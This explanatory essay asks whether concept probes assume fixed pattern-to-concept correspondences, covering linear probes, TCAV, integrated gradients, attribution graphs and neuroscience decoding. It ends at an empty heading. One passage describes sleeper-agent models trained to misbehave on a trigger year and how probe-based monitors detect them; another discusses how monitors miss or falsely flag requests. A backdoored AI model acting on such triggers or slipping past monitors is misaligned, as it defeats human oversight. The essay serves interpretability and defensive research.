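# Does concept probing assume that activity patterns in a neural network stand for fixed concepts?

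## What is a concept probe, and what would a fixed correspondence be?

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts, from the internal activity of an artificial neural network, whether a property that people can name is present in what the network is processing. The property might be that a statement is true, that a character in a story is afraid, or that a user wants help breaking into a computer. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at each stage of processing. Companies have also started to use them for monitoring. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs on its language model Gemini.

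Every probe learns from labelled examples and is then applied to unlabelled material. A probe for fear, for example, works only to the extent that the activity that accompanied fear in the labelled examples still accompanies it in other texts, and perhaps in a retrained version of the network. Some accounts of the brain make this requirement look demanding, because they hold that patterns of activity shift with history and context. An example with two numbers can introduce most of the vocabulary needed to discuss how much probing requires.

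### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the previous layer's output and produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) examined a small open model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each activation. A text of 100 tokens produces 2,800 activations in that model.

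Just as two numbers specify a point on graph paper, 1,024 numbers specify a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the same formulas for distances, angles and straight lines apply there. By a "direction" in a network, researchers mean a direction in this space.

In a transformer, the design behind today's main language models, each layer adds to an activation rather than overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at any layer as the sum of the token's starting list of numbers and everything that earlier components have added. Some of those components, the attention modules, bring in information from other positions, so the activation at the word "bank" differs between a sentence about mortgages and one about herons. It should differ, because the same word can stand for different concepts, and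 the network can tell which one is meant only from the context.

Barez and colleagues use "concept" to mean any reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, even if people have no word for it. Probing requires a narrower kind of concept, a property that a person can name and label in examples, because a probe is trained on those labels.

### A probe with two weights

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. They trained each probe separately and left the network unchanged, so that measuring the network would not affect it. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on an early layer got 94% of its test images wrong, while a probe on one of the last layers got 31% wrong. The later layers put information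 from the photograph into a form that a simple classifier could use, without adding any new information.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that if the classifier is very complex, its success may reveal little about the network. This is why linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, are popular. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the other parts of a probing experiment: a trained network, the activations at a chosen layer, a property to predict, and examples labelled for that property. The probe's accuracy depends on all of these choices.

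Now shrink everything. Suppose a network's activations hold two numbers, and the concept is "this film review is positive". When the network has finished reading a positive review, its activation is (2, 1). After a negative review it is (−2, 1). A linear probe has one weight for each number, written together as w, and a constant b. Its score for an activation h is

w · h + b

where the dot means: multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. Training on these reviews could produce w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Then:

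- positive review: (1 × 2) + (0 × 1) + 0 = 2
- negative review: (1 × −2) + (0 × 1) + 0 = −2

A score above zero counts as "concept present" and a score below zero as "concept absent". A standard formula, the logistic function, turns the scores into probabilities, here about 0.88 and 0.12. With 1,024 numbers, the calculation works the same way but uses 1,024 weights.

An activation of (2, 50) would also score 2, because the second number doesn't affect this probe's score. That number could encode something else, such as the length of the review. Real activations encode many things at once, and a probe measures one of them.

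Published probes differ in how they combine token positions. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested takes activations from one middle layer of the model, scores every token of a prompt with the same weights, and averages the scores.

### Concept directions and steering

On graph paper, the two kinds of review sit at opposite ends of a horizontal line. A concept direction is a line like this, along which examples with a concept separate from examples without it. One way to find it is by subtraction. Here, (2, 1) minus (−2, 1) is (4, 0), which points right.

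In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the fiftieth token on, averaged again over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. This gave one direction per emotion, and the directions also worked as probes on text very different from the stories. Messages about loss or threat scored high on "sad" and "afraid", including messages that name no emotion.

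Concept directions can also be used to steer a network, by adding them to its activations while it runs. In the example, (−2, 1) + (4, 0) = (2, 1), so the later layers receive the same input after a negative review as they would have after a positive one. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a method that needs only two prompts, one expressing a property such as love and one expressing its opposite. The method subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's at a chosen layer and adds the difference to later runs. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude while it chose between pairs of activities, and ranked the activities with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. On average, adding the "blissful" direction at the words for an activity raised its rating by 212 points, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

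Reading a concept from an activation and adding it to one generally require different directions, though so far we have used one direction for both. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat an activation as a sum of vectors, one from each concept, and distinguish each concept's vector from the probe vector that recovers the concept's value. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that these two kinds of vector transform differently under a change of coordinates.

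We can check their point on the film reviews. Suppose we rewrite the network so that it adds the second number of every activation to the first, and the next layer subtracts it again. The network's output stays the same. The reviews' activations are now (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Their difference is still (4, 0), so the direction to add is unchanged. But the old probe now gives 3 and −1, and recovering the scores 2 and −2 takes the weights (1, −1), which point 45 degrees away from the old ones. Anyone who reports that a concept direction has or hasn't moved therefore needs to specify the kind of direction and the coordinates.

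### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure with causal powers, and the content as its meaning. On a map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the terrain. In the two-number network, the vehicle is a 2 in first place and the content is that the review is positive. A probe's weights apply to the vehicle, its label names the content, and the labelled examples link the two.

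*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction for AI researchers, applies the distinction to confusion over the word "feature". Researchers use it for both directions inside a network and properties of the world outside, sometimes in the same paper. In work on attribution, "feature" has a third meaning, a part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, to which a method assigns credit for an output. "Input feature" is a clearer name for this. A "learned feature" is a direction that researchers find without labels and then name based on the inputs that activate it. They usually find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary.

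The same introduction lists candidates for vehicles in the brain: the firing rate of particular neurons, patterns across a population of neurons, and the way activity unfolds over time. If the vehicle is activity unfolding over time, a single activation is only one moment of it.

The vehicle also needs a readout, which is whatever uses an activation, whether a later layer of the network or an experimenter's probe. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that a linear probe can recover a property from the claim that the network's output depends on that property. The first is about how the network forms a representation, while the second is about use and takes an intervention to test.

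### What a fixed correspondence would be

In a fixed correspondence, the same activity pattern always stands for the same concept, and the same concept always has the same pattern. Ordinary words show that one condition can hold without the other. "Sofa" and "couch" each have one meaning, but they share it, so only the first condition holds. The first condition fails for "bank", which has two meanings.

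A network could have synonyms, where one concept has two patterns. Suppose positive reviews land sometimes at (2, 1) and sometimes at (−2, 5), and no negative review lands at either point. Each pattern has only one meaning, but the probe with weights (1, 0) wrongly labels every review at (−2, 5) negative. A network could also have homonyms, where one pattern has two meanings. Suppose every positive review lands at (2, 1), but so does every weather report. The concept has only one pattern, and the probe labels all the positive reviews correctly, but it also labels the weather reports positive.

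Either half can hold over a wider or narrower range:

- **Across contexts.** The network stays the same while the texts, topics, tasks or positions vary.
- **Over the system's lifetime.** The network goes through further training, or an experimenter records from the same brain months later. Neuroscientists speak of representational drift when the activity that accompanies a stimulus or task gradually changes while behaviour stays the same.
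- **Across networks.** Separate training runs produce separate networks. Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, on which the representations themselves converge, from weak universality, on which networks arrive at similar algorithms but may encode them differently.

A correspondence may hold in one of these ranges and fail in another. One network could represent positivity along its horizontal axis for every text, while a second network, trained from a different random start, represents it along the vertical axis. The correspondence would then hold across texts but not across networks, which doesn't matter to a researcher who trains a new probe for each network. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in it, the feature and the set of examples. To claim a fixed correspondence is to claim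 that it still holds when one or more of these vary.

Two activations count as the same pattern if they match in the part that matters to the concept. For example, (2, 1) and (2, 50) are the same pattern if only the first number matters. If whole activations had to match, a fixed correspondence would apply to almost nothing, because hardly any two texts produce identical activations.

Whether a concept appears to have a fixed activity pattern depends largely on how the concept is labelled. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and co-workers on a network trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear probes for "black" against "white" reached an accuracy of 62% to 75%, while probes for "mine" (the player to move) against "yours" (the opponent) reached 99%. Because players alternate, a black piece is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next.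 The pattern for "black" therefore flips with each move, while the pattern for "mine" stays the same.

### Three kinds of change

Activations change with every word, and most of that change is compatible with a fixed correspondence. Suppose a review praises the acting and then calls the last hour unbearable. The activation is (2, 1) after the praise and (−2, 1) after the complaint. It has moved along the concept direction, and the probe's score has correctly dropped from 2 to −2, since the review has turned negative. A high first number still means "positive", as it did before the complaint.

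Further training might change the direction itself, moving positive reviews to (1, 2) and negative ones to (1, −2). The network still separates them as cleanly as before, but vertically. The old probe scores both at 1 and so labels every review positive, while a new probe with weights (0, 1) gives 2 and −2. The information is still there, but the concept now has a different pattern. Researchers measure this change by the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, as here. Real cases can fall in between. In Nabi's small model, the cosine between directions before and after reinforcement learning averaged about 0.45, though newly trained probes still separated the two kinds of question perfectly.

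Finally, suppose the direction stays the same but comes to track a different concept. Activations still gather at (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and the old probe still returns 2 and −2. But the reviews at (2, 1) are now the polite ones, whether positive or negative, and those at (−2, 1) are the rude ones, so a polite negative review scores 2. The same pattern no longer stands for the same concept. Comparing the old and new axes will not reveal this change, because the axis has not moved, so someone has to read the reviews and label them again to detect it.

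If the direction turns or its meaning changes, the correspondence is not fixed, because the rule that linked the first number to positivity no longer holds. If an activation only moves along the direction, the same rule still holds and gives a different positivity value for that one review. A plot of activations changing during a conversation is therefore not evidence against a fixed correspondence until someone has checked which of these changes it shows.

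### Straight lines and moving states

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If so, an activation's extent along a direction should measure how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation should strengthen the concept in the network's behavior. The strong form covers all the concepts a network uses, while the weak form covers only some.

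In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch started from pairs of cases that differ in one concept and worked out how the measuring and the adding are related. They also found such directions in the language model LLaMA-2. The idea has spread fast. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

The hypothesis is about the shape of a representation, though, not its constancy, so evidence against linearity is not evidence against a fixed correspondence. Lee and colleagues survey work that found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a circle can be as permanent as a line. The film reviews were perfectly linear both before and after they moved from the horizontal axis to the vertical, so a linear representation can also change.

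A dynamical account explains a system by how its state changes over time, without appealing to stored items that stand for things. The state is everything about the system at a given moment that, together with any input, determines what happens next. The path the state follows is its trajectory. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states move towards.

A state made of two numbers can show this too. At every step, the state moves halfway towards (2, 1) if its first number is positive, and halfway towards (−2, 1) if it is negative. From (1, 5) it goes to (1.5, 3), then to (1.75, 2), and keeps getting closer to (2, 1). Both (2, 1) and (−2, 1) are attractors. An input then adds 1 to the first number. A system at rest at (−2, 1) jumps to (−1, 1) and moves back to (−2, 1). A system at (−0.5, 1), still on its way to (−2, 1), jumps to (0.5, 1) and ends up at (2, 1). The two systems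 end at different points after the same input because they were in different states when it arrived.

Researchers have studied language networks this way for decades. Barez and colleagues mention that in 1991 Elman followed the trajectories of a small recurrent network, which feeds its previous state back into itself, as it processed a sentence word by word. A transformer has two such trajectories, because activations change from layer to layer at a single word and from word to word at a single layer.

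## What do probes, concept vectors and feature attribution take for granted?

Fitting a linear probe requires very few assumptions. A researcher supplies activations and labels, and the procedure returns the weights that best predict the labels, regardless of whether or how the network uses the labeled property. The researcher makes stronger assumptions when naming the probe and applying it to new texts. Concept vectors and attribution graphs also involve naming what was fitted. Methods that attribute an output to parts of the input do not involve this step, and they require no assumptions about the network's internal patterns.

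### Linear probes

Probes often have to choose among more than two categories. For D categories, Alain and Bengio used the formula

probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W has a row of weights for each category, b has a constant for each, and softmax turns the D scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two categories this reduces to the logistic function from the film-review example, and fitting the probe is ordinary logistic regression.

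Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average cross-entropy over the labelled examples. The cross-entropy for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.88 yields 0.13, while a probability of 0.12 yields 2.12. The average cross-entropy has no false minima in which training could get stuck, so the result depends on the examples and not on where training started.

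A probe can work even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% using those random layers. They worked because the activations contained a statistical regularity that matched the labels, which is all a probe requires.

Naming a probe commits its user to much more. Li and colleagues offer a way to write the commitment as an equation:

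φ(world) = g(f(α(world)))

On the right of the equation, α turns a situation into data, as when a customer's opinion becomes the text of a review. The network's early layers, f, turn the text into an activation, and the probe, g, turns the activation into an answer. On the left, φ is the answer a person would give by judging the situation directly. The paper's example is a network from 2017 that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked sentiment so closely that g only has to pick out that neuron's value. The equation uses the same g for every situation, but the labelled examples test g on only some situations.

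A probe that classifies its training texts correctly can fail on new ones. Suppose every positive film review in the training set is long and every negative one is short, and the activation's first number encodes sentiment and its second encodes length. Positive reviews have activation (2, 3) and negative ones (−2, −3). Training from zero weights moves the weights along the line through those two points, for example to (2, 3). The training reviews then score 13 and −13. But a short positive review, at (2, −3), scores 4 − 9 = −5, so the probe labels it negative.

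The network has not changed in this example, and its first number still stands for positivity. The probe failed because it relied on a link between positivity and length that held in the training texts but not in the new ones. A probe's failure on new material is therefore not evidence against a fixed correspondence until someone has ruled out this explanation.

Some probes carry over well to data unlike the examples they were built from. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and co-workers on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. The researchers computed a direction from short exchanges in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes or no. These exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, but when one triggered and one untriggered prompt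 were picked at random, the triggered one scored higher along that direction more than 99% of the time.

MacDiarmid and co-workers suggested that triggered and untriggered prompts produce such different activations that many directions would separate them. A monitor can work well for that reason, so its success is only weak evidence that the direction stands for danger in both settings.

A monitor does need a fixed correspondence between pattern and concept in both directions. If the pattern for "dangerous request" also occurs with harmless crime fiction, the monitor raises false alarms. If dangerous requests in another language produce a different pattern, the monitor misses them. The correspondence only has to hold for the texts that users actually send, not for all possible texts.

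### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues wanted to explain image classifiers in words that people use, such as "striped", rather than pixel by pixel. They described an interpretation as a function from the network's space of activations to a space of human concepts. A user defines a concept by collecting examples of it. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of these pictures from those of random pictures. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points toward the concept's side.

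So far this is a linear probe under another name, since the vector is the probe's list of weights. The new part was a test of whether the network's output depends on the concept. For each picture x of a zebra, the method computes how fast the score for "zebra" would rise if the activation moved slightly in the "striped" direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here v is the concept vector, f(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, up to the score for "zebra". The gradient ∇h lists how fast that score changes with each number in the activation. The method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), computes the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero.

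The two-number network makes it clear which part stays fixed. Suppose the later layers compute a "recommended" score by multiplying the two numbers of the activation. The gradient at (a, c) is then (c, a), and with v = (1, 0) the sensitivity is simply c. Take four recommended reviews:

- (2, 1) has a sensitivity of 1
- (1, 3) has a sensitivity of 3
- (4, 0.5) has a sensitivity of 0.5
- (−1, −2) has a sensitivity of −2

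Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The same step along v raises the output in three reviews and lowers it in the fourth, because the second number differs. TCAV allows a concept's effect to vary with context, but it assumes that the concept lies in the same direction everywhere. If the network has a second pattern for stripes, the test will miss it. If v stands for something else in photographs of zebras, the score will measure the effect of that instead.

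In the original experiments, "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. But any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. This guards against noise, but a stable vector can still have the wrong name. When they used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because the example photographs showed many suits.

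Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) state in *Explaining Explainability* that naming a concept vector assumes the label completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes. To see how this assumption fails, they built artificial images in which they controlled every shape, colour and texture. A vector for one concept may also separate examples of another. If the example images have stripes only on the left, the vector can encode "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes", because activations in an image classifier often preserve location. Vectors for the same concept at two layers may affect the output differently, so a result at one layer may not hold for the whole network.

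The choice of contrasting examples also affects what a concept vector means, and Nicolson and colleagues found that this effect could be substantial in a skin-cancer classifier. For example, suppose positive film reviews are at (2, 1), where the first coordinate tracks positivity and the second tracks being a film review. Subtracting negative reviews at (−2, 1) gives (4, 0), while subtracting recipes at (0, −3) gives (2, 4). Both vectors would be labelled "positive review", but the second has more to do with being a film review than with being positive.

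TCAV is still widely used, including in medical imaging, but researchers have changed how they compute its concept vectors. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original software used a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. Many researchers now subtract the average activation of the contrasting examples from that of the concept examples. A newer variant, FastCAV, subtracts the average of all examples instead, which changes the vector's length but not its direction.

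Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, found a flaw in the score itself. A concept with no real effect gives sensitivities close to zero, whose signs vary randomly from picture to picture, and TCAV counts only the signs. Using more examples makes the vector more precise but doesn't solve the problem, because even a tiny error can flip the sign of a number near zero. The usual remedy, already proposed by Kim and colleagues, is to average the scores of several vectors, each trained on part of the examples.

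Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the examples for one vector and replacing the votes with

Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the typical error in the sensitivity for that picture, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With an error of 0.1, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. Under their statistical assumptions, each value is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. The correction deals with uncertainty about where the vector points. It still uses one vector for all pictures, and nothing in it checks the vector's name.

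### Credit for parts of the input

Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the parts of one input, such as the words of a review. An obvious measure of credit is the gradient of the output with respect to each input number. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that this measure can fail. In their example, a network's output equals its input x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0.

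Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information. For images this could be a black picture, and for text, word vectors made up of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way:

credit for part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

F is the network's output, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the simple case, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which equals the change in the output. The credits always add up to that change, a property called completeness.

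Integrated gradients also satisfy what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which means that two networks get the same credits if they give the same output for every possible input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines this as dependence only on the mapping from inputs to outputs. After the film-review network was rewritten, the probe needed new weights, but the integrated gradients for every review would be the same. Because the method gives the same results however a network encodes its concepts, it does not assume that the encoding is fixed.

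Integrated gradients, the attribution method of Sundararajan and colleagues, assumes a sensible baseline input to compare against. Take a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3). If the baseline is (0, 0), the first number is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input, so it gets all the credit. If the baseline is (1, 0), the first number never changes, so the second gets all the credit. Even with a fixed baseline, there is more than one way to share credit. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their method with one that changes the numbers one at a time and averages over the possible orders. From (0, 0), that method gives each number half the credit. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

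Feature attribution also requires the parts of the input to be meaningful on their own. The phrase "not bad" is favourable as a whole, so a score for each word describes it poorly. Barez and colleagues list more practical concerns, including that different attribution methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. These weaknesses are serious, but none of them comes from patterns inside the network changing their meaning.

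People assume something like a fixed meaning only when they generalise from a feature attribution. Suppose an attribution shows that the word "unbearable" lowered the score of one review. If someone concludes that the network treats "unbearable" as criticism, they are making a prediction about other reviews, which a review praising a thriller's unbearable suspense might refute. Even then, the prediction is about how a word affects the output, not what an activation stands for.

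### Attribution graphs

Credit can also be shared out among the parts inside a network, but those parts don't come with names. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to share out credit like this. They trained a transcoder, a second network that uses learned features to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has a large dictionary of features, with up to 30 million for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

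For every prompt, the researchers build a new replacement model. They substitute the transcoder for the perceptrons and add a correction for its errors, so that the output matches the original exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. The influence of one feature on another then becomes a simple product:

A = a × w

where a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the weight of its connection to the later one on this prompt. Features and their connections form a graph, which the researchers prune to the parts that matter most for the output.

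Part of w is the same for every prompt, and part depends on the frozen attention. If a feature has an activity of 2, and w is 0.5 in one text and 0.1 in another, its influence is 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. An attribution graph can therefore show the same feature having different effects in different contexts. But the dictionary and the labels stay the same for every prompt. People write the labels after looking at texts that activate each feature, so anyone reading a graph has to assume that a feature's label also fits the prompt at hand.

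The researchers use the labels flexibly. For one prompt, the model had to complete an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "digital" in different spellings and settings, and the researchers treated them as one unit because only the initial D mattered. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they grouped features under "Michael Jordan" and included one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A feature can therefore have several meanings, as long as one of the known ones is relevant, and the researchers look at the prompt to decide which one that is.

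That means researchers could see what they hope to see in the graphs, so Ameisen and colleagues check them by intervening on the original model. On the sum 36 + 59, they reversed the features labelled as a final 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the final digit changed, as the labels would suggest. The new final digit is the one 9 + 9 would give, but reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91, which doesn't fit a similar pattern. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature.

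They acknowledge that labels are usually far too coarse to specify when a feature is active, and that freezing attention hides some of the most interesting steps. When the model chose "B" (1945) from a list of years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced that answer to a feature for the correct option, but could not show how the model identified that option as correct.

### Tracing the source of a probe's score

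An attribution graph normally ends at the model's next token, but a model can represent a concept that doesn't appear in its output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult. If the model's next word is "removed", a graph for that word may not show how the model detected the insult. Their method, concept-targeted attribution, therefore ends the graph at a probe's score, θ · h, where θ is the probe's direction.

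The experiments used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and four concepts. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token. For toxicity, they paired toxic sentences with polite versions of the same content. The sentiment examples came from film reviews, and the truthfulness examples were true and false statements about topics such as cities and translations. For "reasoning", they contrasted questions that require several facts with simple trivia. They drew the graphs at the layer where the average score of the positive examples rose most steeply, as long as the probe's accuracy there was close to its best.

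For each prompt they drew one graph for the probe's score and one for the next token. Then they removed the features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both, and ran the model again. The results for Gemma give the probe's average score, followed in brackets by the share of prompts on which the next token changed:

| Concept | Nothing removed | Features in the probe's graph only | Features in the token's graph only | Features in both |
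|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |

Palit and colleagues' results show that some features clearly matter to the probe and not to the next token. The results don't support their broader conclusion that representing a concept and producing an output rely on separate circuits. Removing the features in both graphs lowered the toxicity score even more than removing those in the probe's graph alone, and it nearly eliminated the truthfulness score, which suggests that much of the circuitry is shared. The researchers also chose the probe-only features because they were missing from the graph for the next token, so these features' small effect on that token is mainly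 a sign that the graphs are accurate.

The reasoning probe gave negative scores on all the test prompts, which Palit and colleagues take to mean that it detects the absence of reasoning. A simpler explanation is possible, because their score leaves out the constant b and they classify examples using a threshold halfway between the averages of the two groups. That threshold need not be zero, so a prompt can score below zero and still count as "reasoning".

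In Llama, the truthfulness probe was right only 55% of the time, little better than guessing, and removing its features left the score almost unchanged.

Among the features that produced the scores, one of the most informative for truthfulness in Gemma responds strongly to place names. This makes sense because the false statements in the collection put capitals in the wrong countries. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs and was about equally active for good and bad reviews, so it probably responds to the text being a review. Another feature, which responds to either-or comparisons such as "formal or casual", appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and none of the trivia questions.

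The probes for truthfulness and reasoning were right on about 88% of held-out examples. But the held-out examples came from the same collections as the training examples and shared their place names and ways of asking questions. Anyone who uses the truthfulness probe on claims about chemistry assumes that whatever raised its score for true statements about cities will also raise it for true statements about chemistry.

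The processing behind a probe can vary as long as the activation ends up on the right side of the probe's boundary. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a randomly chosen feature. Statistics on the graphs' overall shape, such as how concentrated the influence was, also predicted how the probe's accuracy varied from layer to layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

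None of these methods needs an activity pattern to stand for the same concept in every network or every possible context. Researchers fit directions and dictionaries separately for each network. Where the methods depend on a fixed correspondence, a direction has to stand for the same concept in the examples researchers used to name it and in the inputs they later apply it to.

| Method | What stays fixed | What is new for each input | Fixed correspondence needed in ordinary use |
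|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One set of weights | The score | Across contexts, from labelled examples to new inputs; also over time if the network goes through further training |
| TCAV | One concept vector per layer | The gradient of the output | Across contexts, from the concept's examples to the class under test |
| Integrated gradients | The type of baseline, the straight path and the division into parts | All the credits | None |
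| Attribution graph | The dictionary of features and their labels | Active features, attention and connections | Across contexts, from the texts behind the labels to the prompt |
| Concept-targeted attribution | The probe's direction, the dictionary and the labels | Active features, attention and connections | Across contexts, for both the probe and the labels |

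## Does successful decoding show that a pattern stands for a concept?

When a probe labels new examples correctly, the activations must contain information that correlates with the labels. A researcher who concludes that the activations represent the concept is also claiming that this information is about the concept itself, rather than something that tends to accompany it, and that the network uses that information.

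Neuroscientists have argued over these extra claims for years, because they train classifiers on brain recordings in much the same way, a method they call multivariate pattern analysis. In a typical experiment, people in a scanner look at striped patches that tilt one way or the other. The scanner measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain called voxels. The readings from one brain region form a list of numbers, much like an activation, and a linear classifier learns to predict from that list which way the patch tilted.

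### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, give the name "decoder's dictum" to the principle that decodable information is strong evidence of what the brain represents. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity carries information about the conditions.
2. If a pattern of activity represents something, the rest of the brain must be able to decode it.
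3. A representation is a state that carries information in a form the system can use.
4. Neurons plausibly read other neurons by something like a weighted sum, so a linear classifier is a fair stand-in for them.
5. Whatever a linear classifier can decode, the brain therefore probably represents.

They object to the fourth step. Even if neurons do compute weighted sums, the classifier need not compute the same ones. It is "informationally greedy", exploiting any difference that separates the conditions. Suppose the later layers of the film-review network use only the second number of each activation. A probe with weights (1, 0) still labels every review correctly, but it reads only the first number, which has no effect on the network's output.

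Neurons in the primary visual cortex, V1, represent the tilt of lines, and those that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns. In humans the columns have a scale of about 2 millimetres and a typical voxel is wider than that, so each voxel should blur the columns together. Yet classifiers decode tilt from V1 very well. They may use slight differences in how much of each kind of column a voxel contains, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even in a region known to represent tilt, researchers can't tell whether the classifier uses that representation.

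Applying the dictum only to the regions where decoding works best does not make it reliable. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, a region specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Failure to decode a feature does not show that a region lacks it, either. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that some regions strongly represent the identity of faces, yet a classifier trained on scans of the same regions could not decode it.

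A better reply links the decoded information to behaviour. In a 2007 experiment, people judged the shapes of objects, and classifiers could decode the shape category from two visual regions. Only one of these regions, the lateral occipital cortex, allowed decoding when people answered correctly but not when they answered wrongly. This suggests people relied on the information in that region. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but not proof, because activity in an early region can predict behaviour by influencing later regions that put the information into usable form.

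They also suggest testing the geometry of the activity. If a classifier's boundary between animals and objects resembles the one people use, then people should take longer to categorise pictures whose activity lies close to the boundary. Two studies found this. If the classifier relied only on a by-product of the scanning, there would be no obvious reason for it to predict reaction times.

The case against the dictum is somewhat weaker for language models. Researchers can record every number in an activation, whereas a voxel blurs together the activity of many neurons. The later parts of a transformer also begin by computing weighted sums of the activation, so the fourth step is true by design. But an activation with 1,024 numbers has infinitely many possible weighted sums, and the network may not compute the one the probe uses.

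### One pattern, several possible names

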